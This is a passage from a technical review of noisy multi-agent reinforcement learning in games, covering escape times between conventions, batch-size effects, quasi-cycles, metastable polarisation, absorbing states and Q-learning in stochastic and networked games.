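The barrier also depends on β. At β = 2.1, just above the bifurcation, it is 0.0017. For a hundred agents at α = 0.1, the exponent falls from 154 to about 3.4, and the population switches conventions about every 30,000 rounds. A bifurcation diagram of the averaged equation shows two stable branches at both values of β, but the convention lasts only at the larger one.

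### Batch size and transitions

Larger batches reduce noise too, so they should lengthen the wait exponentially. Geng and colleagues derive this for agents who take the better-valued option except for a small probability ε of choosing at random. They reduce a two-player game to one learner who plays against a copy of itself. On each side of Δ = 0, the drift pulls Δ towards a fixed point at some distance G from zero, and the potential is a parabola with a barrier of G²/2. Averaging K rewards divides the noise variance by K, so the rate of leaving a fixed point falls as

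exp(−KG²/(ασ²))

This is the same formula as for the conventions, with K in place of N.

Geng and colleagues test the effect in a stag hunt where two stag hunters get 4 each and two hare hunters get 1 each. If one agent hunts stag and the other hare, the stag hunter gets 0 and the hare hunter gets 2. The agents start out hunting hare, with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.1. They soon switch to stag when batches are small but keep hunting hare when batches are large. For these settings, the exponent for leaving hare hunting is about 0.47K and the exponent for leaving stag hunting is about 20K, so the agents should spend nearly all their time hunting stag.

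The formula requires batches large enough to contain many exploratory choices, which at ε = 0.1 means K well above 20. But at K = 100 the predicted time to leave hare hunting is of the order of e^47, far longer than any simulation could run. The simulated switches therefore probably came from smaller batches, where the formula gives only a rough estimate.

Fewer neighbours can have the same effect as smaller batches. In a public goods game with 105 agents in overlapping groups of three, Geng and colleagues assigned each agent to two, four or eight groups. Agents in fewer groups collected fewer rewards between updates and reached cooperation sooner.

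When exploration is rare, agents sustain mutual cooperation longer than mutual defection if cooperation is risk-dominant, meaning that it earns more than defection against a partner who chooses at random. Hunting stag is risk-dominant in the stag hunt that Geng and colleagues simulate. Their supplement shows that risk dominance is sufficient but not necessary for cooperation to last longer, because how long each outcome lasts depends on the noise near its fixed point as well as the distance to the boundary.

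The stag hunt from the earlier sections shows the difference. Hunting hare gives a reward of 3 whatever the partner does, and it is risk-dominant. At ε = 0.1, hare hunting is farther from the boundary, with G = 1.85 compared with 0.85 for stag hunting. But hare hunters try the stag in only 5% of rounds, so their estimate of its value rests on few samples and σ² is 8.55. For stag hunters, σ² is only 0.45, because they hunt stag often and nearly always succeed, and the hare's reward never varies. The ratio G²/σ² is 0.40 for hare hunting and 1.61 for stag hunting. According to the formula, agents therefore keep the stag convention longer, even though the hare is risk-dominant.

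### Fluctuations that promote cooperation

If noise can move agents between stable outcomes, the sizes of the basins of attraction do not determine where most agents end up. Barfuss and Meylahn (2023), in *Intrinsic fluctuations of reinforcement learning promote cooperation*, tested this in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Their two agents also explore with a fixed probability ε, and they remember what both did in the previous round. Only one of the three stable pairs of strategies supports cooperation robustly. In this pair, called win-stay, lose-shift, each agent cooperates if both made the same choice in the last round and defects otherwise, so the agents return to cooperation after mutual defection.

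Barfuss and Meylahn first ran a noise-free, deterministic version from 250 random sets of initial values for each combination of settings. At best, 40–50% of the runs led to win-stay, lose-shift, and only when α and ε were both below about 0.1. They then simulated learners with batches of 2,048 or 4,096 rounds, at α = 0.3 and ε = 0.1. The share of pairs using win-stay, lose-shift rose steadily to more than 80%, about twice the deterministic maximum. The shares of the other two strategies rose and then fell, as expected if noise dislodges agents from them more easily.

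The deterministic percentage is the size of a basin, while the simulated percentage also depends on how much time the agents have had to leave the other outcomes. Agents took on the order of 100,000 rounds to reach cooperation with batches and a million without them, although the run without batches also had a lower α and ε. Stopping such a simulation early may therefore underestimate cooperation.

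More noise was not always better, however. Barfuss and Meylahn tried batches of 1,000 to 10,000 rounds with several values of α and ε, and batch size had no consistent effect. When α and ε were 0.1 or 0.2, batches of 3,000 to 5,000 combined high cooperation with fast learning. Exploring in 30% of rounds led to little cooperation at any batch size. Barfuss and Meylahn suggest that win-stay, lose-shift is the most stable pair under noise, but they did not calculate any escape times. The later formula by Geng and colleagues does not show whether they are right, because it applies to agents without memory.

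### Cycles around a stable fixed point

Noise can change a population's behaviour even if the population stays near a stable fixed point. When the eigenvalues there are complex, a disturbance in the averaged equation spirals into the fixed point. In a noisy system, new disturbances keep restarting the spiral, so the agents circle the fixed point indefinitely, in what physicists call a quasi-cycle.

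In *Intrinsic noise in game dynamical learning*, Tobias Galla demonstrated this with two players of rock-paper-scissors who update the values of all three options after each batch. One of the settings, in the notation used here, was α = 0.01 and β = 10, which gives the map eigenvalues of 0.99 ± 0.058i. A small disturbance then circles the fixed point once in about 108 updates and shrinks by 60% over that cycle, so noise still affects the players' choices a full cycle later. With batches of 10 rounds, a linear calculation gives a typical deviation of 0.07 in the probability of playing rock, around an average of one third. With single rounds it gives about 0.2, which is too large for a linear approximation to be reliable.

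The phase of a quasi-cycle drifts at random, so averaging many runs hides the cycles. They appear as a peak in the power spectrum, which measures how strongly a single run fluctuates at each frequency. In Galla's simulations, the spectra agreed closely with theory even for small batches.

Increasing the batch size K distinguishes a quasi-cycle from a limit cycle. The amplitude of a quasi-cycle falls as 1/√K, while that of a limit cycle approaches a fixed size. In *Cycles of cooperation and defection in imperfect learning*, the spectra for different batch sizes collapsed onto a single curve after rescaling by K, except at K = 1. *Learning to play public good games* (2011) also found noise-sustained cycles in group games, at settings where deterministic learning converges.

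Quasi-cycles also affect learning rules designed to converge. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* (2011) studies one such rule, lagging anchor, which draws each player's strategy towards a running average of that player's past strategies. In matching pennies and rock-paper-scissors, the players' strategies settle at the Nash equilibrium if the players know each other's strategies, but keep cycling around it if they have to estimate them from a limited number of moves.

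### Polarisation that ends

A long-lasting state in a simulation can look permanent. Banisch and Olbrich (2017), in *Opinion Polarization by Learning from Social Feedback*, proposed a model in which agents learn which of two opinions to hold. At each step, a random agent expresses an opinion to a random neighbour, usually the opinion it values more and occasionally the other. The neighbour approves if it prefers the same opinion and disapproves otherwise, and the speaker updates the value of the opinion it expressed. On networks with cohesive groups, the population often split into two camps, although agents can only influence one another towards agreement. Banisch and Olbrich described the split as stable and gave sufficient game-theoretic conditions for it.

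*How Social Reinforcement Learning Can Lead to Metastable Polarisation* (Meylahn and Meylahn, 2024) proves that agents on any connected network reach consensus with probability one, so polarisation cannot last forever.

1. Consensus is permanent. Once all agents prefer the same opinion, every neighbour approves of it and disapproves of the other, so further learning only strengthens the preference.
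2. Consensus is always within reach. Wherever there is disagreement, some agent has a neighbour who prefers the other opinion. If chance selects this pair often enough in a row, the agent changes its mind. A finite series of such events leads to consensus, and its probability is at least some p > 0 from every state.
3. The chance of avoiding consensus through k such periods is therefore at most (1 − p)^k, which goes to zero as k grows.

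The proof gives no useful estimate of the waiting time, so Meylahn and Meylahn studied it by simulating 100 agents at α = 0.25 and ε = 0.1 for up to 10 billion rounds per run. The original simulations had stopped after 2 million rounds. In one run, a camp of just under 20 agents formed within 10,000 rounds and survived for more than 5 million, and then the whole population quickly agreed. Waiting times were longest on sparsely connected networks and had a heavy tail, meaning that a few runs took far longer than most.

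The learning rate probably has a large effect on these times. If three quarters of an agent's neighbours are in its own camp, its values approach 0.5 for its own opinion and −0.5 for the other. At α = 0.25, four disapprovals in a row are enough to reverse its preference. At α = 0.01, it would take 110 in a row, or a longer period with an unusually high share of disapprovals. Polarisation is therefore temporary at any fixed α and becomes permanent only in the limit where α shrinks over a fixed stretch of rescaled time. The stability that Banisch and Olbrich describe holds in that limit, whereas the proof by Meylahn and Meylahn applies to fixed α.

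Meylahn and Meylahn also connect the model to the voter model, in which a random agent copies the opinion of a random neighbour. They change the learning rule so that a speaker keeps talking to the same neighbour until it prefers that neighbour's opinion, and prove that the preferences then follow the voter model exactly. The voter model can stay polarised for a long time on some networks, and they conclude that the original model can too, because every sequence of events under the modified rule is also possible under the original one. But a possible sequence may be extremely unlikely, so the connection does not show how long polarisation lasts in the original model, and their simulations are better evidence of that.

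Even consensus becomes temporary under a small change to the rule, in which both agents in a conversation express an opinion, explore and learn. An agent with the majority view can then meet disapproval from a partner who is only exploring, and after enough such meetings it changes its preference. Because every pattern of preferences recurs, it is more useful to ask what share of the time the population spends in each than whether it will reach consensus.

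### Rules with absorbing states

Consensus in the asymmetric opinion model is an absorbing state, which the agents can reach but never leave. Such states can make the agents' long-run behaviour contradict the averaged equation, even when the equation has only one stable fixed point.

*Reinforcement Learning Dynamics in Social Dilemmas* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and Gotts, 2008) examines this noise for Bush–Mosteller learners. Each agent raises the probability of the action it just took if the reward exceeds its aspiration level, and lowers it otherwise, without storing any action values. Cross learning is the special case in which every reward exceeds the aspiration level.

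Take a prisoner's dilemma that pays 3 each for mutual cooperation and 1 each for mutual defection, while a lone defector gets 4 and a lone cooperator 0. The aspiration level is 2. If both agents cooperate with probability x, the expected change in x per round is

α(1 − x)[½(1 − x)² − (3/2)x²]

This is zero at x = 1/(1 + √3) ≈ 0.37, which is stable, and at x = 1, which is unstable because the expected change just below it is negative. The averaged equation therefore predicts 37% cooperation from any start with 0 < x < 1. But *Transient and asymptotic dynamics of reinforcement learning in games* (Izquierdo, Izquierdo and colleagues, 2007) proved that the agents converge to full cooperation with probability one.

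Each round of mutual cooperation satisfies both agents and multiplies their probability of defecting by 1 − α/2. Over an unbroken run of cooperation, these probabilities shrink geometrically and their sum is finite, so there is a positive chance that neither agent ever defects again. The average change near x = 1 is negative because a defection causes a large drop, but the drop does not occur if neither agent defects. Whenever a run of cooperation ends, the agents later begin another, until one run lasts forever.

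The time agents take to reach full cooperation depends heavily on α. At α = 0.5, two agents who each cooperate 90% of the time have a 44% chance of never defecting again. If they start from the fixed point at 0.37, the chance is about 0.15% at α = 0.5 and of the order of 10⁻²² at α = 1/16. Agents can also reach full cooperation less directly, so these probabilities do not give the exact waiting time, but they agree with the simulations. At α = 0.5, nearly all of 1,000 runs had reached almost certain cooperation after 512 rounds. At α = 1/16, the runs were still clustered around 0.37 after 2,097,152 rounds.

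Izquierdo and colleagues divide the process into three periods, using terms from earlier work in economics. In the medium run, the agents follow the averaged equation towards its fixed point; in the long run, they stay near that point; and in the ultralong run, they reach the absorbing state. The first two periods are too short to notice when α is large. With a small α, the agents may never reach the absorbing state in practice, and the averaged equation is the better description even though it is wrong about where they eventually end up.

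Rare mistakes can also move agents out of absorbing states. Izquierdo and colleagues let agents occasionally "tremble", or take the action they did not intend. At α = 0.5, a tremble probability of one in a thousand was enough to break up cooperation occasionally. With an aspiration level of 0.5 and no trembles, mutual cooperation and mutual defection are both absorbing, and agents who start at 90% cooperation end up cooperating in about 70% of runs and defecting in the rest. In simulations with rare trembles, the population eventually spent nearly all its time defecting. Defection persists because a mistaken cooperation punishes the agent that made it and rewards its partner for defecting, whereas a single mistaken defection can end cooperation.

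Softmax learners with bounded rewards cannot lock in to one option completely. In the coordination game at β = 3, for example, Δ stays between −1 and 1, so a learner always chooses each option with a probability of at least 4.7%.

### When a stochastic differential equation is enough

A stochastic differential equation keeps the drift of the averaged equation and adds a random term whose variance matches that of the actual updates. It can predict the spread of values around a fixed point, the correlations between agents and the frequency of quasi-cycles. Near a stable fixed point the equation can be linearised, and standard formulas then give these quantities from the Jacobian and the noise variance. *Effects of noise on convergent game learning dynamics* reports that these predictions agree well with simulations when the deterministic dynamics are stable. For a prisoner's dilemma, Galla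 accurately predicted the distribution of defection rates with batches of 10, 100 and 1,000 rounds.

The approximation requires many small random steps, so that their sum is close to normally distributed. Rarely chosen options can violate this condition even in large batches. According to Geng and colleagues, the noise variance of an option's value is inversely proportional to K times the option's probability. This relationship holds only if a typical batch contains the option many times.

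Escape times are harder to approximate than ordinary fluctuations, because they depend on sequences of rewards so improbable that the normal distribution misstates their probability. In the coordination game, a stochastic differential equation with the correct variance at every Δ gives an exponent of 0.255N/α, compared with about 0.22N/α for the actual rewards. For ten agents at α = 0.1, its escape time is about twenty times too long. The equation is still useful for showing how the escape time changes with α, N or K, but a reliable estimate requires the full distribution of the rewards or direct simulation.

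Adding noise does not correct a wrong drift. A stochastic differential equation with the equal-rate drift would still not reproduce the long cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma of Goll and colleagues.

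## Changing environments, memory and greedy choice

In the games so far, the same combination of choices always gave the same expected rewards. But a fleet that overfishes this year will find fewer fish next year, and a partner may refuse to cooperate today because of what happened yesterday. Modellers represent both situations with a stochastic game, also called a Markov game. It has several states, each with its own rewards, and the agents' choices influence which state comes next.

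### Separate values for each state

An agent that can see the state s stores two values for each state, Q_A(s) and Q_B(s), so each state has its own value difference Δ(s) and choice probability p(s). Each update changes only the chosen option's value in the current state.

Let μ(s) be the long-run share of rounds that the game spends in state s if the agents keep their present choice probabilities. Let M(s) be the larger of the agent's two values in s, and F_A(s) the average of M over the states that can follow when the agent chooses A in s. The averaged equation for option A is then

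dQ_A(s)/dt = αμ(s)p(s)[r_A(s) + γF_A(s) − Q_A(s)]

The equation for B has 1 − p(s) in place of p(s). Both equations are the frequency-aware ones with an extra factor, μ(s), because agents also learn slowly about states they rarely visit.

Dropping both factors gives the equal-rate version:

dΔ(s)/dt = α[r_A(s) − r_B(s) + γ(F_A(s) − F_B(s)) − Δ(s)]

The discount factor remains here because one option may lead to a better state than the other. With a single state, F_A and F_B are equal, so it cancels. F_A and F_B also depend on the values themselves, so the value differences alone no longer form a complete system.

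*Emergent Fast-Slow Dynamics in Multi-Agent Q-Learning for Networked Stochastic Games* (Geng, Barfuss and Chen, 2026) studies an example in which neighbours on a network play a donation game. An agent that cooperates loses 0.5, and its partner gains 5 in a rich state or 1.2 in a poor one. The next state is rich with probability 0.8 if both cooperate and 0.3 otherwise.

Within a single round, defecting is always better by 0.5. But if the partner cooperates, cooperating raises the chance that the next state is rich by 0.5. When everyone cooperates, being in the rich state is worth 3.8 more than being in the poor one. With γ = 0.8, the higher chance of a rich state adds 0.8 × 0.5 × 3.8 = 1.52 to the value of cooperating, which exceeds the 0.5 lost in the current round by 1.02. If γ is below about 0.26, defecting is better even against partners who always cooperate.

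### Fast states and slow values

The share μ(s) assumes fixed choice probabilities, but these change as the agents learn. Using it is reasonable if the distribution of states settles much faster than the values change.

In the donation game, suppose agents cooperate with probability x in the rich state and y in the poor one. The next state is rich with probability 0.3 + 0.5x² after a rich state and 0.3 + 0.5y² after a poor one. These two probabilities never differ by more than 0.5, so any deviation from the long-run shares of rich and poor states at least halves each round. At α = 0.001, an update moves a value only a thousandth of the way to its target. The shares therefore settle long before the agents' behaviour changes noticeably.

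Barfuss and colleagues took this separation to its extreme in a 2019 paper that much of the later work on stochastic games builds on. Their agents learn from infinitely large batches, which contain every option in every state infinitely often, so all values update at full speed and μ(s) disappears from the update. It is used only to calculate the average reward. The agents are also given the exact long-term value of each next state under current behaviour, whereas an ordinary Q-learner relies on its own estimates, which can lag behind. The limit is therefore a map for learners that update all values at the same rate and have up-to-date expectations.

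Such a deterministic map can miss outcomes in which identical agents take opposite roles, as one of their games shows. In each of two states, a lone defector gets 10 and its partner gets nothing, while mutual cooperation brings each agent only 3 or 4. The agents do best by taking turns, with one defecting in the first state and the other in the second, which earns each of them 5 per round on average. When the agents' initial probabilities differed by 0.02 in each state, they learned to take turns if γ was high enough. When both started at exactly 0.5, they did not learn it at any γ. The game treats both agents alike, so the map keeps identical agents identical, whereas the random choices of real learners would break the tie.

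Kerzreho (2025), in *Homogenization of Multi-Agent Learning Dynamics in Finite-State Markov Games*, proves that when learners update after every round, their values follow the averaged equation as α goes to zero. The average is over the long-run distribution of both states and choices, so the equation keeps the factors μ(s) and p(s). Kerzreho's motivation is that pricing algorithms might learn to keep prices high without any agreement between sellers, and most research on this relies on simulation.

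As in the basic averaging theorem, the values must stay bounded and the updates must change smoothly with them. The choice probabilities must also change smoothly with the values, and the states must mix. Mixing means that, within some fixed number of rounds, the game's state has at least some fixed, positive chance of no longer depending on where it started, whatever values the agents hold.

The proof divides time into blocks that are long enough for the states to settle but short enough for the values to barely move. Ignoring constants, the best block length is α^(−2/5), or about 16 rounds at α = 0.001. The resulting bound on the expected error is of order α^(1/5), so reducing the bound tenfold requires a learning rate 100,000 times smaller. The actual error may be much smaller, but the paper reports no simulations to test this. Like the basic averaging theorem, the result covers only a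 fixed stretch of rescaled time.

Mixing can be slow if the state changes only after a rare choice. Suppose two agents leave a state only when one of them defects, which happens once in 10,000 rounds. At α = 0.001, their values for frequently chosen actions have time to adapt fully to that state before it changes, so an average over all states describes the agents poorly. The theorem still holds in the limit of small α, but α would have to be far below 1/10,000 for the approximation to be accurate. In his Q-learning example, Kerzreho adds a fixed rate of random choice to the softmax rule, which keeps every option reasonably common.

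### A hundred agents on a network

Geng, Barfuss and Chen tested the averaged equations on the two-state donation game with 100 agents on a regular lattice, at α = 0.001, β = 1 and γ = 0.8. Each pair of neighbours has its own state, which depends on what both of them do. *A Pair-Approximation Method for Modelling the Dynamics of Multi-Agent Stochastic Games* points out that a single average opponent cannot represent this, so the equations follow pairs of neighbours together with their state. An agent with k neighbours can learn about a state whenever at least one of its k games is in that state, so the equations use 1 − (1 − μ(s))^k in place of μ(s).

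The predicted cooperation rates were very close to the average of 10 runs, and the runs were so similar that the paper gives no measure of their spread. Equations that assume settled states matched well for α below about 0.001. Agents with more neighbours learned faster, because k neighbours provide a batch of k rewards per round.

The shares of rich and poor states reached their predicted values within one round. However, this was an easy test of the separation of speeds. If agents cooperate equally often in both states, the next state in this game does not depend on the current one, so one round is enough.

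In both theory and simulation, cooperation rose to almost 100% in both states, which Geng, Barfuss and Chen describe as convergence. But cooperation this high cannot be a fixed point at β = 1. Even if all its partners always cooperated, an agent with accurate value estimates would value cooperating only 1.02 more than defecting, so under the softmax rule it would cooperate 73% of the time. For identical agents, the only fixed point is at about 45% cooperation in both states.

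The agents are therefore probably in a metastable phase like the one Goll and colleagues found in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, where the value of defecting stays too low because hardly anyone defects. The equations reproduce this phase because they include the choice probabilities. The close match is good evidence that the equations hold over the time simulated, but not that cooperation lasts.

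### Remembering earlier rounds

The same theory covers agents with memory if the state consists of the remembered moves. If two agents remember the last round of a game with two options, there are four states, and each agent has one value difference per state. Remembering two rounds gives 16 states, and remembering three gives 64.

Barfuss and Mann (2022), in *Modeling the effects of environmental and perceptual uncertainty*, use this method for agents with short histories and also study agents that observe the state imperfectly. If two states look the same to an agent, it learns one average reward for both, and this average depends on how often each state occurs. The long-run distribution of states therefore affects the values that agents approach as well as how fast they approach them, even with infinite batches. In some games, poorer information helped by stabilising chaotic learning or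 leading agents out of a social dilemma.

In *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, Geng and colleagues work out which strategies are stable in a repeated donation game when agents remember the previous round. Cooperating costs c and gives the partner b. As before, the agents choose at random with a small probability ε.

Barfuss and Meylahn also studied win-stay, lose-shift, in which agents cooperate if their previous choices matched and defect otherwise. While both cooperate, each earns b − c per round. An agent that defects once earns b, but both agents defect in the next round and earn nothing, after which cooperation resumes. Defecting gains c now and loses b − c a round later, so cooperation is stable if γ(b − c) > c. With b = 5 and c = 1, this requires γ > 0.25, or γ > 0.32 if agents explore with ε = 0.1.

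A stricter strategy, grim trigger, cooperates only after mutual cooperation. With b = 5, c = 1 and ε = 0.1, it is stable for γ between 0.23 and 0.89. Above that range, agents that have stopped cooperating weight future rewards heavily enough to try cooperating again, in case the partner does too. Always defecting is stable at every γ, but in simulations with γ = 0.999 and batches of 64 rounds, noise moved initially defecting agents out of its basin of attraction, and they learned win-stay, lose-shift.

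### When choices jump

These agents use the ε-greedy rule. With two options, an agent takes the one it values more with probability 1 − ε/2 and the other with probability ε/2. As long as no agent's preference changes, the choice probabilities are constant and the averaged equations are linear. Geng and colleagues prove that a fixed point is stable whenever each agent's preferred option at that point is strictly better for it, given what the others do.

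At Δ = 0, the probability of choosing A jumps from ε/2 to 1 − ε/2. This jump violates both the smoothness condition of the basic averaging theorem and Kerzreho's condition on the choice probabilities, so neither result covers ε-greedy learners there.

The equations give Δ a different rate of change on each side of the boundary. If both rates have the same sign, the path crosses the boundary. If Δ falls on the positive side and rises on the negative side, the path slides along Δ = 0. Aleksei Filippov's method describes this motion by mixing the equations from the two sides in the proportion that keeps Δ at zero. The path can come to rest if this mixture also leaves both values unchanged.

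### Cooperation without a reason to cooperate

Geng and colleagues found such a resting state in the donation game without memory, where defecting is always better by c. The equal-rate equation does not have this resting state. If A stands for cooperating, the equation is dΔ/dt = α(−c − Δ), so Δ falls to −c from any higher starting value and the agents end up defecting.

The frequency-aware equations behave differently. Suppose two agents have identical values, with b = 2, c = 1, ε = 0.1 and γ = 0, and both options have a value of 0.894. The table gives the rates of change in rescaled time on either side of the boundary.

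| Quantity | Both prefer cooperating | Both prefer defecting |
|---|---|---|
| Value of cooperating | +0.006 | −0.090 |
| Value of defecting | +0.050 | −0.754 |
| Value difference Δ | −0.044 | +0.664 |

While both agents prefer cooperating, an occasional defection brings a high reward, so the value of defecting slowly rises. Once it exceeds the value of cooperating, both agents switch. Defecting now brings almost no reward because the partner defects too, so the value of defecting falls quickly. The agents rarely cooperate in this phase, so the value of cooperating barely changes and is soon the higher of the two again. The slow rise and quick fall balance if the agents prefer cooperating 94% of the time. When random choices are included, they cooperate in 89% of rounds.

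The two values can be equal even though defecting always gives a higher reward, because the agents cooperate and defect at different times. About 44% of an agent's defections happen while its partner prefers cooperating, and these give an average reward of 1.9. The other 56% happen while both agents prefer defecting, and these give 0.1. The average reward for defecting is therefore 0.894, the same as for cooperating.

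The resting state exists if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

The limit is 0.29 for b = 2c and 0.55 for b = 5c. The share of rounds in which the agents cooperate is

½ + ½√[(b(1 − ε)² − c)/(b − c)]

This is close to 1 when exploration is rare and falls to one half at the limit. Discounting multiplies the values at the resting state by 1/(1 − γ) but changes neither formula.

Mutual defection is also stable, so the outcome depends on the starting values. When exploration is very rare, agents end up defecting only if they initially prefer to defect and their initial value for cooperating is lower than what mutual defection earns. Otherwise, they reach the cooperative resting state.

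In the averaged equations, this state lasts indefinitely, unlike the metastable cooperation of softmax learners. But the analysis assumes that both agents have identical values and therefore switch at the same moment, which independent random choices do not guarantee. It also assumes updates after every round. Larger batches make the speeds more equal. In the example, the same calculation with the batch speeds gives a resting state that survives with batches of up to six rounds and disappears at seven.

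Wunder, Littman and Babes (2010), in *Classes of Multiagent Q-learning Dynamics with ε-greedy Exploration*, had already classified the averaged behaviour of such learners in two-player, two-option games. They found that in some games similar to the prisoner's dilemma, learners can earn more than at the Nash equilibrium, depending on their starting values. The 2026 analysis adds an exact limit on exploration for the donation game and identifies unequal update speeds as the cause.

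### Learners with neural networks

All the Q-learners described so far store each value in a separate table entry. Many modern systems instead use a neural network, which calculates the values from a shared set of adjustable numbers called weights. Updating the value of one option then usually changes the values of others too.

Suppose each update moves the other option's value by a fraction κ of the change in the chosen one. With G_A and G_B for the gaps between each value and its target, the averaged equations become

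dQ_A/dt = α[pG_A + κ(1 − p)G_B]

dQ_B/dt = α[κpG_A + (1 − p)G_B]

For κ strictly between −1 and 1, the fixed points are the same as for a table, because both rates are zero only if both gaps are zero. But the value of a neglected option now changes. In the prisoner's dilemma of Goll and colleagues, cooperating agents defected only about once in 6.6 million rounds after the value of cooperating had risen to 15. With κ = 0.5, that rise would also increase the value of defecting by about 7. The agents would then defect roughly once in 10,000 rounds, so the long cooperation would end much sooner. In a real network κ also changes during learning, so this corrected equation is still only a rough approximation.

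Kerzreho's theorem allows any list of adjustable numbers, so it could in principle apply to the weights of a neural network. The differential equation would then need one variable per weight, and the theorem's conditions are harder to meet. The values in a table stay bounded because each update moves one value part of the way to a bounded target. In a network, an update that corrects one value can push another away from its target, and errors can grow when the targets depend on the network's own estimates.

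Barfuss and colleagues note that batch learning has been interpreted as a form of experience replay, which helps to stabilise networks by training them repeatedly on stored rounds. However, these rounds may come from earlier behaviour, whereas the deterministic limit assumes that the whole batch reflects current behaviour.

These arguments make an averaged description of neural-network learners plausible, but they are not a test of it. Geng, Barfuss and Chen report close agreement for tabular agents. A direct test would be to train networks in the same two-state game, measure how strongly updates to one option affect the other, and check whether the paths approach the predicted ones as α shrinks.
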